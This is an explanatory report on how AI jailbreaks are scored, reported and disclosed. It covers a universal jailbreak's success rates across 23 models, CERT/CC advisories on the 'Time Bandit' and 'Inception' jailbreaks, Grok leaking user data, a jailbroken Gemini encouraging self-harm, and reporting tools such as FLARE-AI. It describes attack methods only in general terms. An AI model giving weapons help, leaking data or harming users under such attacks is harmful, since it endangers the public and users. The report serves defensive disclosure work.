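The most obvious objection is that developers would grade reports about their own products. Resilient Cyber compares this to letting software vendors maintain the scoring system for their own vulnerabilities, which some do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a related problem that a scale alone wouldn't solve. FAR.AI, the non-profit Gleave leads, tests models for many developers before release, yet it says companies still dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

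Published criteria would help a little, because a finder could ask the company to explain its score on each axis. Outsiders can also measure some of the axes themselves. For example, anyone with the prompts can repeat Anthropic's comparison with weaker models if those models are publicly available.

Discoverability is harder to measure for a single technique, but testers can measure how hard a model is to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of UK AISI describes how the institute times its testers. A developer can't reasonably claim that finding a jailbreak takes months of specialist work if a skilled tester can break its model in an afternoon. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

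For AI agents, software could do some of the grading. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) introduces a scale that runs from L0, when an agent does only what its user asked, to L6, when each harmful step makes the last one worse. At L6, an agent might send private data to an outsider and then delete the record. A program reads the log of the agent's actions and grades the worst one by fixed rules, so nobody has to estimate what might have happened. In one test, a defence appeared to have stopped every attack, but grading by the scale showed that the agent had still taken an action outside its permitted area.

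A panel of leading AI models mostly ranked the cases in the same order as the fixed rules, but had trouble recognising chains in which the harm builds up. The rules therefore work better where a log exists, but they can't be used to grade a chatbot's written answer, because its harm depends on what a reader does with it.

The log-based scale also accounts for how a model is used, which the CJS leaves out. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on an agent that controls a company's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot. A developer often doesn't know how its customers use a model, so customers would have to assess that part themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, since most never adapted CVSS scores to their own circumstances either.

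### When weaker models catch up

A jailbreak's severity level can fall even if the developer fixes nothing. Once another widely available model can do the same task, the capability gain drops to zero. The same happened with Log4Shell once scanners could find it. Open-weight models are likely to cause many of these reductions. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) tested models on 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16% and the best two were below 1%.

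These figures measure how often models comply, not how useful their answers are. An open-weight model may readily write poor exploit code that adds nothing to what attackers already have. So before lowering a score, the developer has to compare the models' results on the particular task, as Anthropic did.

Letting the baseline move is right for triage, because staff can then focus on jailbreaks that still give attackers something new. But a falling CJS level doesn't mean the world is safer. If every company's models get better at hacking at the same time, attackers can become much more dangerous even though no single jailbreak gives a large capability gain over the baseline. A government that wants to know the total risk needs a different measure.

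The baseline also needs a rule about whether other jailbroken models count as existing tools. Suppose two companies' best models are equally good at hacking, and the same jailbreak works on both. If each company could count the other's jailbroken model, both could score the flaw as zero, and neither would have a reason to fix it. Anthropic could prevent this by counting only what other models can do without a jailbreak. Each score should also include its date and the tools used in the comparison, so that others can tell when it is out of date.

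### Adding points on an exponential scale

Adding points seems a strange way to reach levels that are each several times as serious as the last. It can make sense, though, if each point stands for multiplying the danger by some amount. Suppose the danger of a jailbreak is a product:

danger = gain × breadth × ease × availability

Adding points is equivalent to multiplying the factors, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If each point on any axis doubled the danger, the publicly posted Log4Shell jailbreak in the table, with 12 points, would be 2^8 = 256 times as serious as the secret one, with 4.

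This reading also explains why only a zero for capability gain ends the scoring. A breadth score of 0 means the jailbreak works on one vulnerability, which multiplies the danger by one and adds nothing to the sum. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new multiplies the danger by zero, which has no logarithm, so the scale needs a separate rule for that case. CVSS has a similar rule for flaws that cause no harm.

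The weakness of adding the scores is that it treats every point as equal. A difficult, little-known jailbreak that gives expert-level help might score 4, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 6. A fairly easy, better-known jailbreak that offers slightly more than a public scanner might score 1, 1, 2 and 2, also for a total of 6. Many security teams would worry much more about the expert-level one. Staff could raise its level, but they couldn't lower the other jailbreak's level if they thought it was too high.

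Anthropic calls the scale only "logarithmic in spirit" and has asked for criticism. It could test the points by having outside experts rank past jailbreaks without seeing the scores, then adjust the points until the scores mostly match the experts' ranking.

### Jailbreaks for biological weapons

Anthropic designed the CJS for hacking, and its criteria would not transfer easily to biology. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, cyber threats are developing faster than others partly because they are entirely digital and the skills involved are easy to check. A tester can run exploit code and see within minutes whether it works. Testing a model's advice on making a biological weapon by following it would be dangerous, so a developer has to rely on expert opinion or indirect tests to judge whether the advice would help.

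The other axes also have problems. A narrow jailbreak that helps with only one pathogen could score 0 for breadth, even though one pathogen might be enough for a catastrophe. Ease of weaponization mostly measures skill with language models, but a biological attacker also needs materials, a laboratory and practical experience.

Scoring discoverability could also make biological jailbreaks look less serious. Davies reports that testers took about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The extra protection would lower the discoverability score, even though a single success could do far more harm. Anthropic lets staff raise a jailbreak's severity level, which would cover some of these cases, but if they had to do this for most biological jailbreaks, the points would be of little use.

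A developer could keep the four axes and write separate tests for each field. 0DIN does something similar for the content of answers. By March 2026 its score covered seven subjects, including nerve agents and anthrax, and an answer about anthrax must score at least 70% on its test to qualify for a bounty. This measures how much dangerous content an answer contains, but not whether the content goes beyond a textbook, which capability gain is meant to capture. A developer would need specialists to judge that. It would also have to keep their checklists secret, so outsiders would find a biological score much harder to check than a cyber one.

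## Reporting one jailbreak to many developers, 2025–2026

If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the finder has to contact each company separately, and each has its own rules about what it accepts. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, began trying to report one such jailbreak in September 2025. He says some developers have since fixed the flaw, while others have released new models that still have it.

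### One prompt against 23 models

Barton-Cooper found the jailbreak by accident while doing safety research at MATS, a non-profit. He planned to publish his code. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* (Barton-Cooper, 2026) recounts how, on 9 September, he began to wonder whether someone could misuse one of the prompts in the code. Two or three hours later he had turned the prompt into a jailbreak that worked reliably on one model. Within about three days he knew that it worked unchanged on three of the four leading models of the time.

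He later tested a refined version on 23 models from seven developers, using 179 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. An AI model graded how specific and convincing each answer was, and he counted only answers with a perfect score. A biologist at the non-profit SecureBio read some of the biology answers from Gemini and Grok. Some were incomplete or scientifically wrong, but the biologist judged that the models had given extensive, usable detail on especially dangerous topics.

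Most of the models can either answer at once or reason first. The table gives the result for whichever setting was more vulnerable.

| Developer | Earlier model | Jailbreak success | Later model | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% |
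| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.6% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | Kimi K3 | 20.1% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 Fast | 30.2% | Grok 4.5 | 0.6% |
| Z.ai | – | – | GLM-5.2 | 13.4% |

Meta's 0.6% is a single answer and probably a grading error. The published test includes no OpenAI models.

Success rates fell at five of the six developers with two models in the table, but those five didn't necessarily act on his report. Newer models may resist jailbreaks better in general.

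The developers probably couldn't all have used the same fix. When Barton-Cooper removed one part of the prompt, its success rate fell by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it still worked about half the time. A filter that recognised only that part might therefore have protected Claude but not Gemini.

Developers also disagree about which answers are harmful. The jailbreak did not work at all on Claude Opus 4.6, but the model answered 15 of the 179 questions when asked directly, nearly always with a note that the information was already public. One company may treat an answer as a serious failure while another allows it, so a finder may have to argue about severity with each company.

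### Where the reports went

Barton-Cooper says he tried to reach every affected developer, through official channels where they existed and informal ones otherwise. He doesn't say which of them replied. He and Gleave wrote in an August 2026 essay that only OpenAI and Anthropic had specific routes for jailbreak reports, and that the NDAs in their bounty programs could have stopped him from warning other companies. It would therefore make sense for someone in his position to contact the companies without NDAs first.

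With other developers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found they had to contact acquaintances on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings, which most outsiders can't do. Google's products offered a form for reporting illegal content as well as the thumbs-down button, but according to the form, filling it in did not guarantee any action.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, told people in its bounty rules to report problems with models to a safety e-mail address. Barton-Cooper sent his report there in October 2025, with screenshots of several very harmful answers, and got only an automated reply.

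According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI usually triaged reports to its bounty for conventional security flaws within about a day and resolved them within about three weeks. Barton-Cooper's report went to a different address because it concerned the model's behaviour.

SpaceXAI may still have used his report. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak when he first tested it, between September and November 2025. When he retested it, the jailbreak worked on only 11.2% of the questions. He also noticed a new label for biological risk in the visible parts of Grok's reasoning, just before the model refused to answer. This suggests the company added protection to a model it had already released, but he couldn't confirm that it did so because of his report.

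A short reply would have cleared this up. Without one, Barton-Cooper couldn't help check the fix, tell other developers what had worked, or know when it was safe to publish.

SpaceXAI has also been slow with a flaw that looks much more like ordinary data theft. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported on 20 August that outsiders could still get Grok to leak users' chats and other personal information, although researchers had told the company about the flaw in June. The separate treatment of jailbreaks therefore can't fully explain the company's slowness.

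Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies stay quiet because they fear lawsuits. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help someone prove negligence. This may well influence company lawyers, but silence offers little protection, because the person who reported the flaw still has the e-mail and the automated reply, which a court could take as evidence that the company knew about the flaw and did nothing.

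### What 264 AI companies accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how AI companies in general handle outside reports. They took a sample of 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They looked for each company's reporting rules in security.txt files, on three bounty platforms and through search engines, then checked the company's website.

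No reporting channel was found at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a disclosure programme without rewards, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their rules.

Companies like those Barton-Cooper dealt with did better than these averages. Among companies that provide AI models, only 8% had no reporting channel and 48% mentioned AI flaws. Data-science platforms, 68% of which had no channel, accounted for much of the difference.

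A company can have a reporting channel without accepting reports of jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues counted how often companies' rules explicitly accepted or excluded each kind of AI flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
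| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The numbers are small, so one more company accepting jailbreaks instead of excluding them would have raised the share from 27% to 36%. The general pattern is still believable, with companies accepting reports of flaws that expose data or their own technology and often excluding flaws in what a model says. A finder whose jailbreak also exposes someone's data should therefore describe that exposure first.

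Written rules don't always match what companies do. Cursor, a coding tool, had a policy that didn't mention AI flaws, yet the company had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. Piao and colleagues also couldn't see the rules of private bounty programs.

The exclusions matter because discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents in the study. Only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The 41% figure is probably somewhat high, since journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a security flaw that a company quietly fixed.

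Finders can also struggle to work out whom to tell. Many companies build their products on another company's model, and a customer may not know which one. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies either forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use. For a jailbreak like Barton-Cooper's, forwarding would be better, because the finder may never have heard of most of the affected products.

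### What nine leading developers offered in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, reviewed nine leading developers using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found public information about bounties at five of them.

| Developer | What the bounty covered | Top reward | Rules on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biological jailbreaks and security flaws | $35,000 | NDA |
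| OpenAI | Biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, April to June 2026 | $25,000 | NDA |
| Google | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | $20,000 | Finder decides when, but should warn Google first |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extracting training data | $30,000 | Finder must give Meta reasonable time first |
| xAI | Conventional security flaws | $20,000 | Confidential until the report is closed |
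| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | No public bounty found | – | – |

A panel of experts graded each developer on how it assesses risk, which included outside reporting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got C+, Meta D+ and xAI D−, while the four developers without a bounty failed. These grades are a poor guide to how a company treats people who find flaws, because bounties were only one of six things the panel considered. Google got the same grade as Anthropic despite refusing to pay for jailbreaks.

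The institute praises Meta in its summary because the company's bounties cover "catastrophic risk factors", but the institute's detailed evidence describes a bounty restricted to privacy and security. If the detailed evidence is right, Barton-Cooper's jailbreak would not have qualified.

The review also came too early to include Anthropic's public programme for cyber jailbreaks or OpenAI's permanent bounty, both of which started in July 2026. They made reporting easier at the two companies that already offered the most to people who report flaws.

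### Google's case for leaving jailbreaks out

Google opened a dedicated bounty program for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that the program excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems, although Google still encouraged people to report them. Google's main reason for excluding them is that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, arguing that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

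Good evidence supports them, including the classifier that Anthropic retrained after Amazon's report. Barton-Cooper's own results are also suggestive. His jailbreak worked on nearly every question with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which he tested without external safeguards. Meta's later Muse Spark 1.1 blocked all 179 attempts when it reasoned first and 114 when it didn't. He suspects that Meta has software that monitors the model's reasoning for signs of misuse.

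Results on Google's own models fit its argument better. The jailbreak's success rate fell from 99.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 34.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which looks like gradual progress through training. But the jailbreak still works on about a third of dangerous questions, and that is a strong reason to add a faster defence while training continues.

Google has given as another reason that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", according to Piao and colleagues. This is true when someone gets a chatbot to swear, but a jailbreak that helps someone make a chemical weapon could harm other people. Barton-Cooper also showed that an attacker could use his jailbreak against the user. Someone who runs an app on top of a model could secretly wrap each customer's message in the jailbreak. In an informal test of this, Gemini 2.5 Pro encouraged a simulated user in distress to harm themselves.

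A more practical objection is that jailbreak reports are hard to check. Google explains in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that when its staff fail to reproduce a problem, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the problem occurs only about once in a hundred tries. Google could avoid most of this difficulty by requiring a minimum success rate, as OpenAI does for hijacked agents, and a jailbreak that works 99% of the time would easily qualify.

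Google also objects to treating all jailbreaks alike. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told WIRED that an outside report on jailbreaks was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He is right, but that is a better reason to sort reports by severity than to exclude them.

Google's reasons justify not paying for every jailbreak, but not the lack of a proper place to report serious ones, because a company can receive reports without paying for them. Barton-Cooper notes that FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks in the flagship models of Google and SpaceXAI. FAR.AI found none in the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with specific routes for reporting them. The reports may not explain the difference, since a company that spends heavily on safeguards is also more likely to invite people to test them.

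### The finder's legal risk

People who try to get harmful answers from a model usually break the developer's terms of use. Barton-Cooper's published test involved about 7,500 jailbreak attempts on models from seven companies. The most likely penalty for breaking the terms is a closed account, which would also prevent the finder from checking a fix. A developer could in principle also sue for breach of contract.

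Criminal law is a smaller risk for someone who only types prompts into their own account. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bans accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a system that are closed to them, but not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. The ruling should help Ines, who asked a public chatbot questions. It would help her much less if she had hijacked an agent and read another customer's files.

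Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy covers testing for security flaws, and many developers say a jailbreak isn't one. When a company excludes jailbreaks from its security programme, it refuses to pay the finder and may also weaken their legal position.

A developer's promise of safe harbour removes some of this risk and is useful evidence that the finder had authorisation. But it binds only the developer that makes it, so it can't stop a prosecutor or another company from taking legal action. Someone who tests seven companies' models therefore needs a promise from each company.

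Such promises are still uncommon. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses at roughly 54 companies, about a fifth of their sample. The clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but only 18% of the others. Even these clauses may not cover jailbreaks. Meta's, for example, protects only researchers who fully comply with its bounty terms, and the bounty is for privacy and security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this problem is common because many security programmes exclude jailbreaks.

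Bounty platforms have only partly filled the gap. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added AI flaws to their report categories. This makes a jailbreak easier to submit, but the finder still doesn't know whether the company accepts jailbreak reports, and therefore whether any safe harbour applies. Anthropic's public programme for Fable 5 is clearer because the company expressly invites reports of cyber jailbreaks of that model.

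### Publishing without telling the developer

Some people who find jailbreaks skip private reporting. The best known is Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who usually posts results on X. In August 2025 OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, and offered $500,000 in a challenge to find new risks in them. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that Pliny announced a jailbreak publicly instead of submitting it, and claimed to have obtained help with drugs, weapons and malware. OpenAI had found in testing that the models were about as resistant to jailbreaks as its hosted model o4-mini.

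Pliny was also behind the disputed Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Pliny published the alleged bypass along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. Anthropic has not confirmed that the prompt is genuine.

Reporting the jailbreak privately would have achieved less for gpt-oss than for Fable 5, because OpenAI couldn't fix the copies people had downloaded. It could still have used the report to improve its next model.

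Publishing does get a company's attention. Anthropic responded publicly to Pliny's claims, while xAI sent an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's private e-mail. If companies respond faster to posts on X than to private reports, more finders will post there.

Pliny also independently developed a jailbreak of GPT-5.2 using techniques similar to Barton-Cooper's. This is another sign that a long embargo may not keep such methods secret, and a reason for developers to act quickly.

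When Barton-Cooper finally published, he chose a middle course between secrecy and Pliny's approach. He gave success rates for every model and described the methods, all already published by other researchers, in general terms, but kept the prompt secret. AI safety institutes and affected developers can ask for a fuller version. He admits that naming the most vulnerable models may attract attackers to them, but he decided to accept that risk because defenders and the public also need to know which models are unsafe, and several developers had been slow to act.

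### Transluce's written policy

Barton-Cooper had to make these decisions alone, and thinks that no independent researcher should have to. An organisation can at least settle them in advance, as Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026). Transluce wrote the policy to fit AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find, and follow it.

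Transluce separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- people widely agree that it is undesirable
- attackers could use it to cause concrete harm soon
- a specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce will generally tell the developer first about conventional security holes and a small number of the most serious safeguard failures, including universal jailbreaks. It will generally publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer because the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem.

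Most problems with a model's behaviour fall into the other category, including flattery, manipulation and harmful responses to people with mental-health problems. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether the developer could and would fix the problem in time, and whether the public would be safer knowing about it immediately. This is sensible because an attacker gains little from learning that a chatbot flatters people, while a user who knows can choose a different one.

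The third condition is hard to apply to jailbreaks because Google and its critics disagree about whether a feasible fix exists. If Google is right that a repair takes years, a universal jailbreak might not count as a security vulnerability, although Transluce lists it as one. Google's argument would also give Transluce less reason to wait, since an embargo is meant to give the developer time for a fix. A company that wants finders to keep jailbreaks secret should therefore promise a quick defence rather than insist that none is possible.

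A 60-day limit would have let Barton-Cooper publish in December 2025 what he told xAI in October, but he waited at least eight months longer. Transluce might not have published the prompt either, because its policy lets it withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when nobody can repair the affected system. It may also withhold some attack prompts from the developer, to check later whether a fix works on prompts the developer hasn't seen.

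In the most debatable exception to its policy, Transluce may publish without first warning developers that offer no safe harbour or have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This protects its staff and gives companies a reason to adopt better rules, but it would put a company's users at some risk, since attackers could learn of the flaw as soon as the company did. An NDA can also override the policy if Transluce accepts one in return for special access to a model.

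If a security vulnerability might affect other companies' models, Transluce may warn those companies too. It would first have to find someone at each company who reads such warnings, as Barton-Cooper had to.

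## CERT/CC's joint advisories and the FLARE-AI reporting tool

A coordinator such as CERT/CC spares people who find flaws from having to search for the right person at each company. In 2025, CERT/CC published two notes on jailbreaks of commercial chatbots, one involving only ChatGPT and the other involving eight companies' services.

### One report, many companies

Suppose Ines finds that her jailbreak also works on five other companies' models. She reports it once to CERT/CC instead of writing to all six companies. CERT/CC's staff try to reproduce the jailbreak, work out who else may be affected, and contact each company privately through VINCE, their online platform for handling such cases. Everyone keeps the flaw secret until an agreed date. Before then, each company can say whether its product is affected and write a public statement. On that date, CERT/CC publishes one note with a description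 of the flaw, the companies' statements and Ines's name.

The publication date is hard to choose because the companies work at different speeds. If one of them announces its fix after a week, it may reveal a method that still works on the other five models. If everyone waits for the slowest company, the flaw has to stay secret longer and users of all six models stay uninformed. CERT/CC's main power is deciding when to publish, since it can't order anyone to fix a flaw.

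### A jailbreak of ChatGPT

Dave Kuszmar reported a jailbreak called "Time Bandit", which worked by confusing ChatGPT about the historical period under discussion. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published its note, VU#733789, on 30 January 2025. That gave OpenAI 45 days, half the time Project Zero allows.

*ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) reports that CERT/CC staff reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. ChatGPT removed the tester's prompt, displayed a notice that the prompt broke the rules, and then answered it anyway. OpenAI's monitoring apparently detected the request but did not stop the answer. Engineers may be able to fix such a fault without retraining the model.

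CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw and quoted a spokesperson who thanked the finder. It didn't explain what OpenAI had changed or describe any test of the fix. Its staff already knew how to reproduce the attack, so they could have tried it again and published the result, which would have been more useful than the quotation.

### Eight services and one recorded reply

On 25 April 2025, CERT/CC published a second note, VU#667211, about two more jailbreaks. Kuszmar had reported one, called "Inception", which used layers of fiction. Jacob Liddle had reported the other, which got models to talk about their own refusals. Nearly the same wording worked on every affected service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a weakness common to many AI systems.

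The Inception jailbreak affected all eight services below, and Liddle's affected all except Meta AI. The dates and replies come from CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025).

| Company and service | Notified | Days until publication | Recorded reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | An ordinary jailbreak, not a flaw in the architecture |
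| Google, Gemini | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta, Meta AI | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X, Grok | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Not listed | – | – |

CERT/CC's note leaves the official statement field blank for six of the seven companies, but it also says that various affected vendors provided statements and altered their services. Some companies may have replied without filling in the field. OpenAI seems to have done this in January, when CERT/CC quoted its spokesperson but also recorded that it had received no statement. The blank entries are therefore weak evidence that companies stayed silent. They are still a serious gap, because readers can't tell which companies fixed the jailbreaks.

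CERT/CC listed DeepSeek's service among those affected by Inception but recorded the company's status as "Not Affected". DeepSeek had argued that the secret settings its model appeared to reveal were hallucinations, so the attack was only a jailbreak and had leaked nothing. "Not Affected" therefore seems to mean that DeepSeek didn't count a jailbreak as a vulnerability, although a reader would naturally conclude that the attack had failed. DeepSeek also promised to keep improving its defences. Neither of CERT/CC's notes has a CVE identifier.

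The embargo also gave X 17 days to respond, while five other companies had 50. If 17 days were enough, CERT/CC could have published earlier by notifying everyone at once, and if they weren't, it published too soon for Grok's users. Microsoft learned of the jailbreaks along with the public, unless it had heard through another channel.

### A definition of a flaw for AI

According to Cattell and colleagues, CERT/CC had already published a note about machine learning in 2019, after researchers found a way past the security company Cylance's malware detector. That flaw didn't get a CVE either. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate process for AI called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected model behavior that falls outside the purpose and limits the developer has set for the model.

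The developer would have to publish that purpose and those limits in a model card, a document that describes a model and its intended uses. The card would cover the whole system, including any filters. For example, the maker of a malware detector might promise that it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files and misses 10% of malicious ones.

A finder would submit examples and argue that they contradict the card. The developer would check that the examples support the claim, then decide whether the problem is within the card's limits. It could reject the report on statistical grounds if, say, the finder had sent only the failures. A finder who disagreed could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data without making it public.

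After accepting a report, the developer would keep the examples and rerun them regularly, because a flaw that is gone from one version can return in the next. Barton-Cooper had to do this kind of retesting himself.

The proposal's weakness is that developers write the standard they are judged by. Cattell and colleagues would let a developer exclude known problems that it can't or won't fix within a year, and one of their sample exclusions covers all prompt injections. A company that now keeps jailbreaks out of its bounty could keep them out of its model card too. The proposal would require developers to accept reports about any use that becomes common, even if the card left it out. That would help people who use a chatbot for medical advice, for instance, but probably not people who report a rare and dangerous jailbreak.

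### A trial with 495 hackers

The organisers of a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference tried this process in August 2024. Over two days, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its safety filter, WildGuard. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the judges handled the reports.

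The judges had to review each report individually, as a small scientific argument. They sent most reports back after the first check, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known weakness instead of a systematic failure. To keep participants interested, they began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. They then received so many single-prompt jailbreaks that they stopped paying $50 for them after the first day. The change annoyed one security engineer, but after several talks with the judges he learned to gather better evidence and eventually earned $2,350.

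The reports also helped the judges find a mistake in their set-up. When WildGuard caught a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Participants didn't know this, just as outsiders usually don't know how a company connects its model to its filters.

The contest software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide their failed attempts. A company with a hosted model may have similar records, but CERT/CC doesn't, so it has to trust the finder's figures or repeat the tests. The judges also doubted the event would have worked without them in the room to explain what they wanted. A coordinator that receives reports online has to get most of this information from a form.

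### What a triage team learns from the form

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors, proposed a form for reporting AI flaws. The paper also supplies legal wording that companies can copy to offer researchers safe harbour. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), this protection should cover account bans as well as lawsuits. Longpre and Appel summarise the form and the paper's other proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

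The paper's most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw. Besides the developers, recipients could include suppliers of training data, websites that host models, app makers and government agencies. The centre would decide how long to wait before telling the public and handle requests for more time.

The table combines fields from this form with ones from FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that several of the same authors released in 2026.

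| Field | What it helps a triage team decide |
|---|---|
| Model, version and means of access | Which product to test and which engineers to ask |
| Time and session identifier | Which records to look up |
| Examples and steps to reproduce | Whether the flaw is real |
| How often the bad output appears | Whether it is a pattern, and how many tests to run |
| Policy that the output breaks | Whether the report is in scope |
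| Whether harm has already happened | Whether to treat it as an incident |
| Whether someone could exploit it on purpose | Whether the security team should handle it |
| Severity for individuals and for society | How urgent it is |
| Plans to publish | How much time is left |
| Reporter's country | Which laws may apply |

The means of access matters because a flaw in Claude, for example, may appear only on Anthropic's website, only in its programming interface or only in another company's product. If Ines's report had included the frequency, the engineer would have known not to stop after ten attempts. The form has two questions about severity because a chatbot that flatters people may do little harm to each user but a lot of harm to society as a whole.

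Coordinators consider it critical to know a reporter's plans to publish when setting priorities, since an embargo is of little use if the details are about to become public. But *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included a question about these plans.

### How FLARE-AI works

The forms in that comparison had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers had never heard of CERT/CC, and some didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

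Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about a better reporting form. People who find flaws wanted it to be short, while the companies receiving reports wanted detail. FLARE-AI therefore has only six required fields in its basic version, compared with 13 in CERT/CC's form, and up to 30 fields in total. It first asks whether harm has occurred, whether someone could misuse the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. If a report involves abuse material, the form does not accept it and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

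FLARE-AI produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests who should receive it. The reporter can send the report through FLARE-AI to the organisations they choose, or download it and send it themselves. The tool doesn't keep a central store of reports, which would be an obvious target for attackers.

Reports sent to CERT/CC, one of the possible recipients, go into VINCE, where CERT/CC's experts and a specialised AI security team review them. CERT/CC can assign a CVE and publish a note for flaws that warrant it. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project and leads the AI security team, told Carnegie Mellon University that people who find a problem in one model usually don't check whether other vendors have it too.

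The sample report that Longpre and colleagues published shows why someone needs to check a report. It concerns the 2024 attack that recovered the last layer of OpenAI's older models. The report names only OpenAI's system as affected and lists OpenAI and a flaw database as recipients, but Google also had to change its interface because of the attack. CERT/CC's staff might catch an omission like this, but FLARE-AI can't be relied on to do so because it bases its suggestions on what the reporter enters.

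The sample report is also tagged as an incident that has already caused harm, although the researchers had OpenAI's permission and deleted what they extracted. The sample is only a demonstration, but a triage team that trusted such a tag on a real report could give it the wrong priority.

### Evidence that FLARE-AI helps

Security researchers tested early versions of the FLARE-AI form in the summer of 2025 by reporting real flaws they had found before. They complained about unclear terms and missing "unknown" options, and the designers made changes in response. Longpre and colleagues don't say how many testers there were, how long they took or how complete their reports were. The sessions probably made the form easier to use, but they don't show whether it gets flaws fixed sooner, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research.

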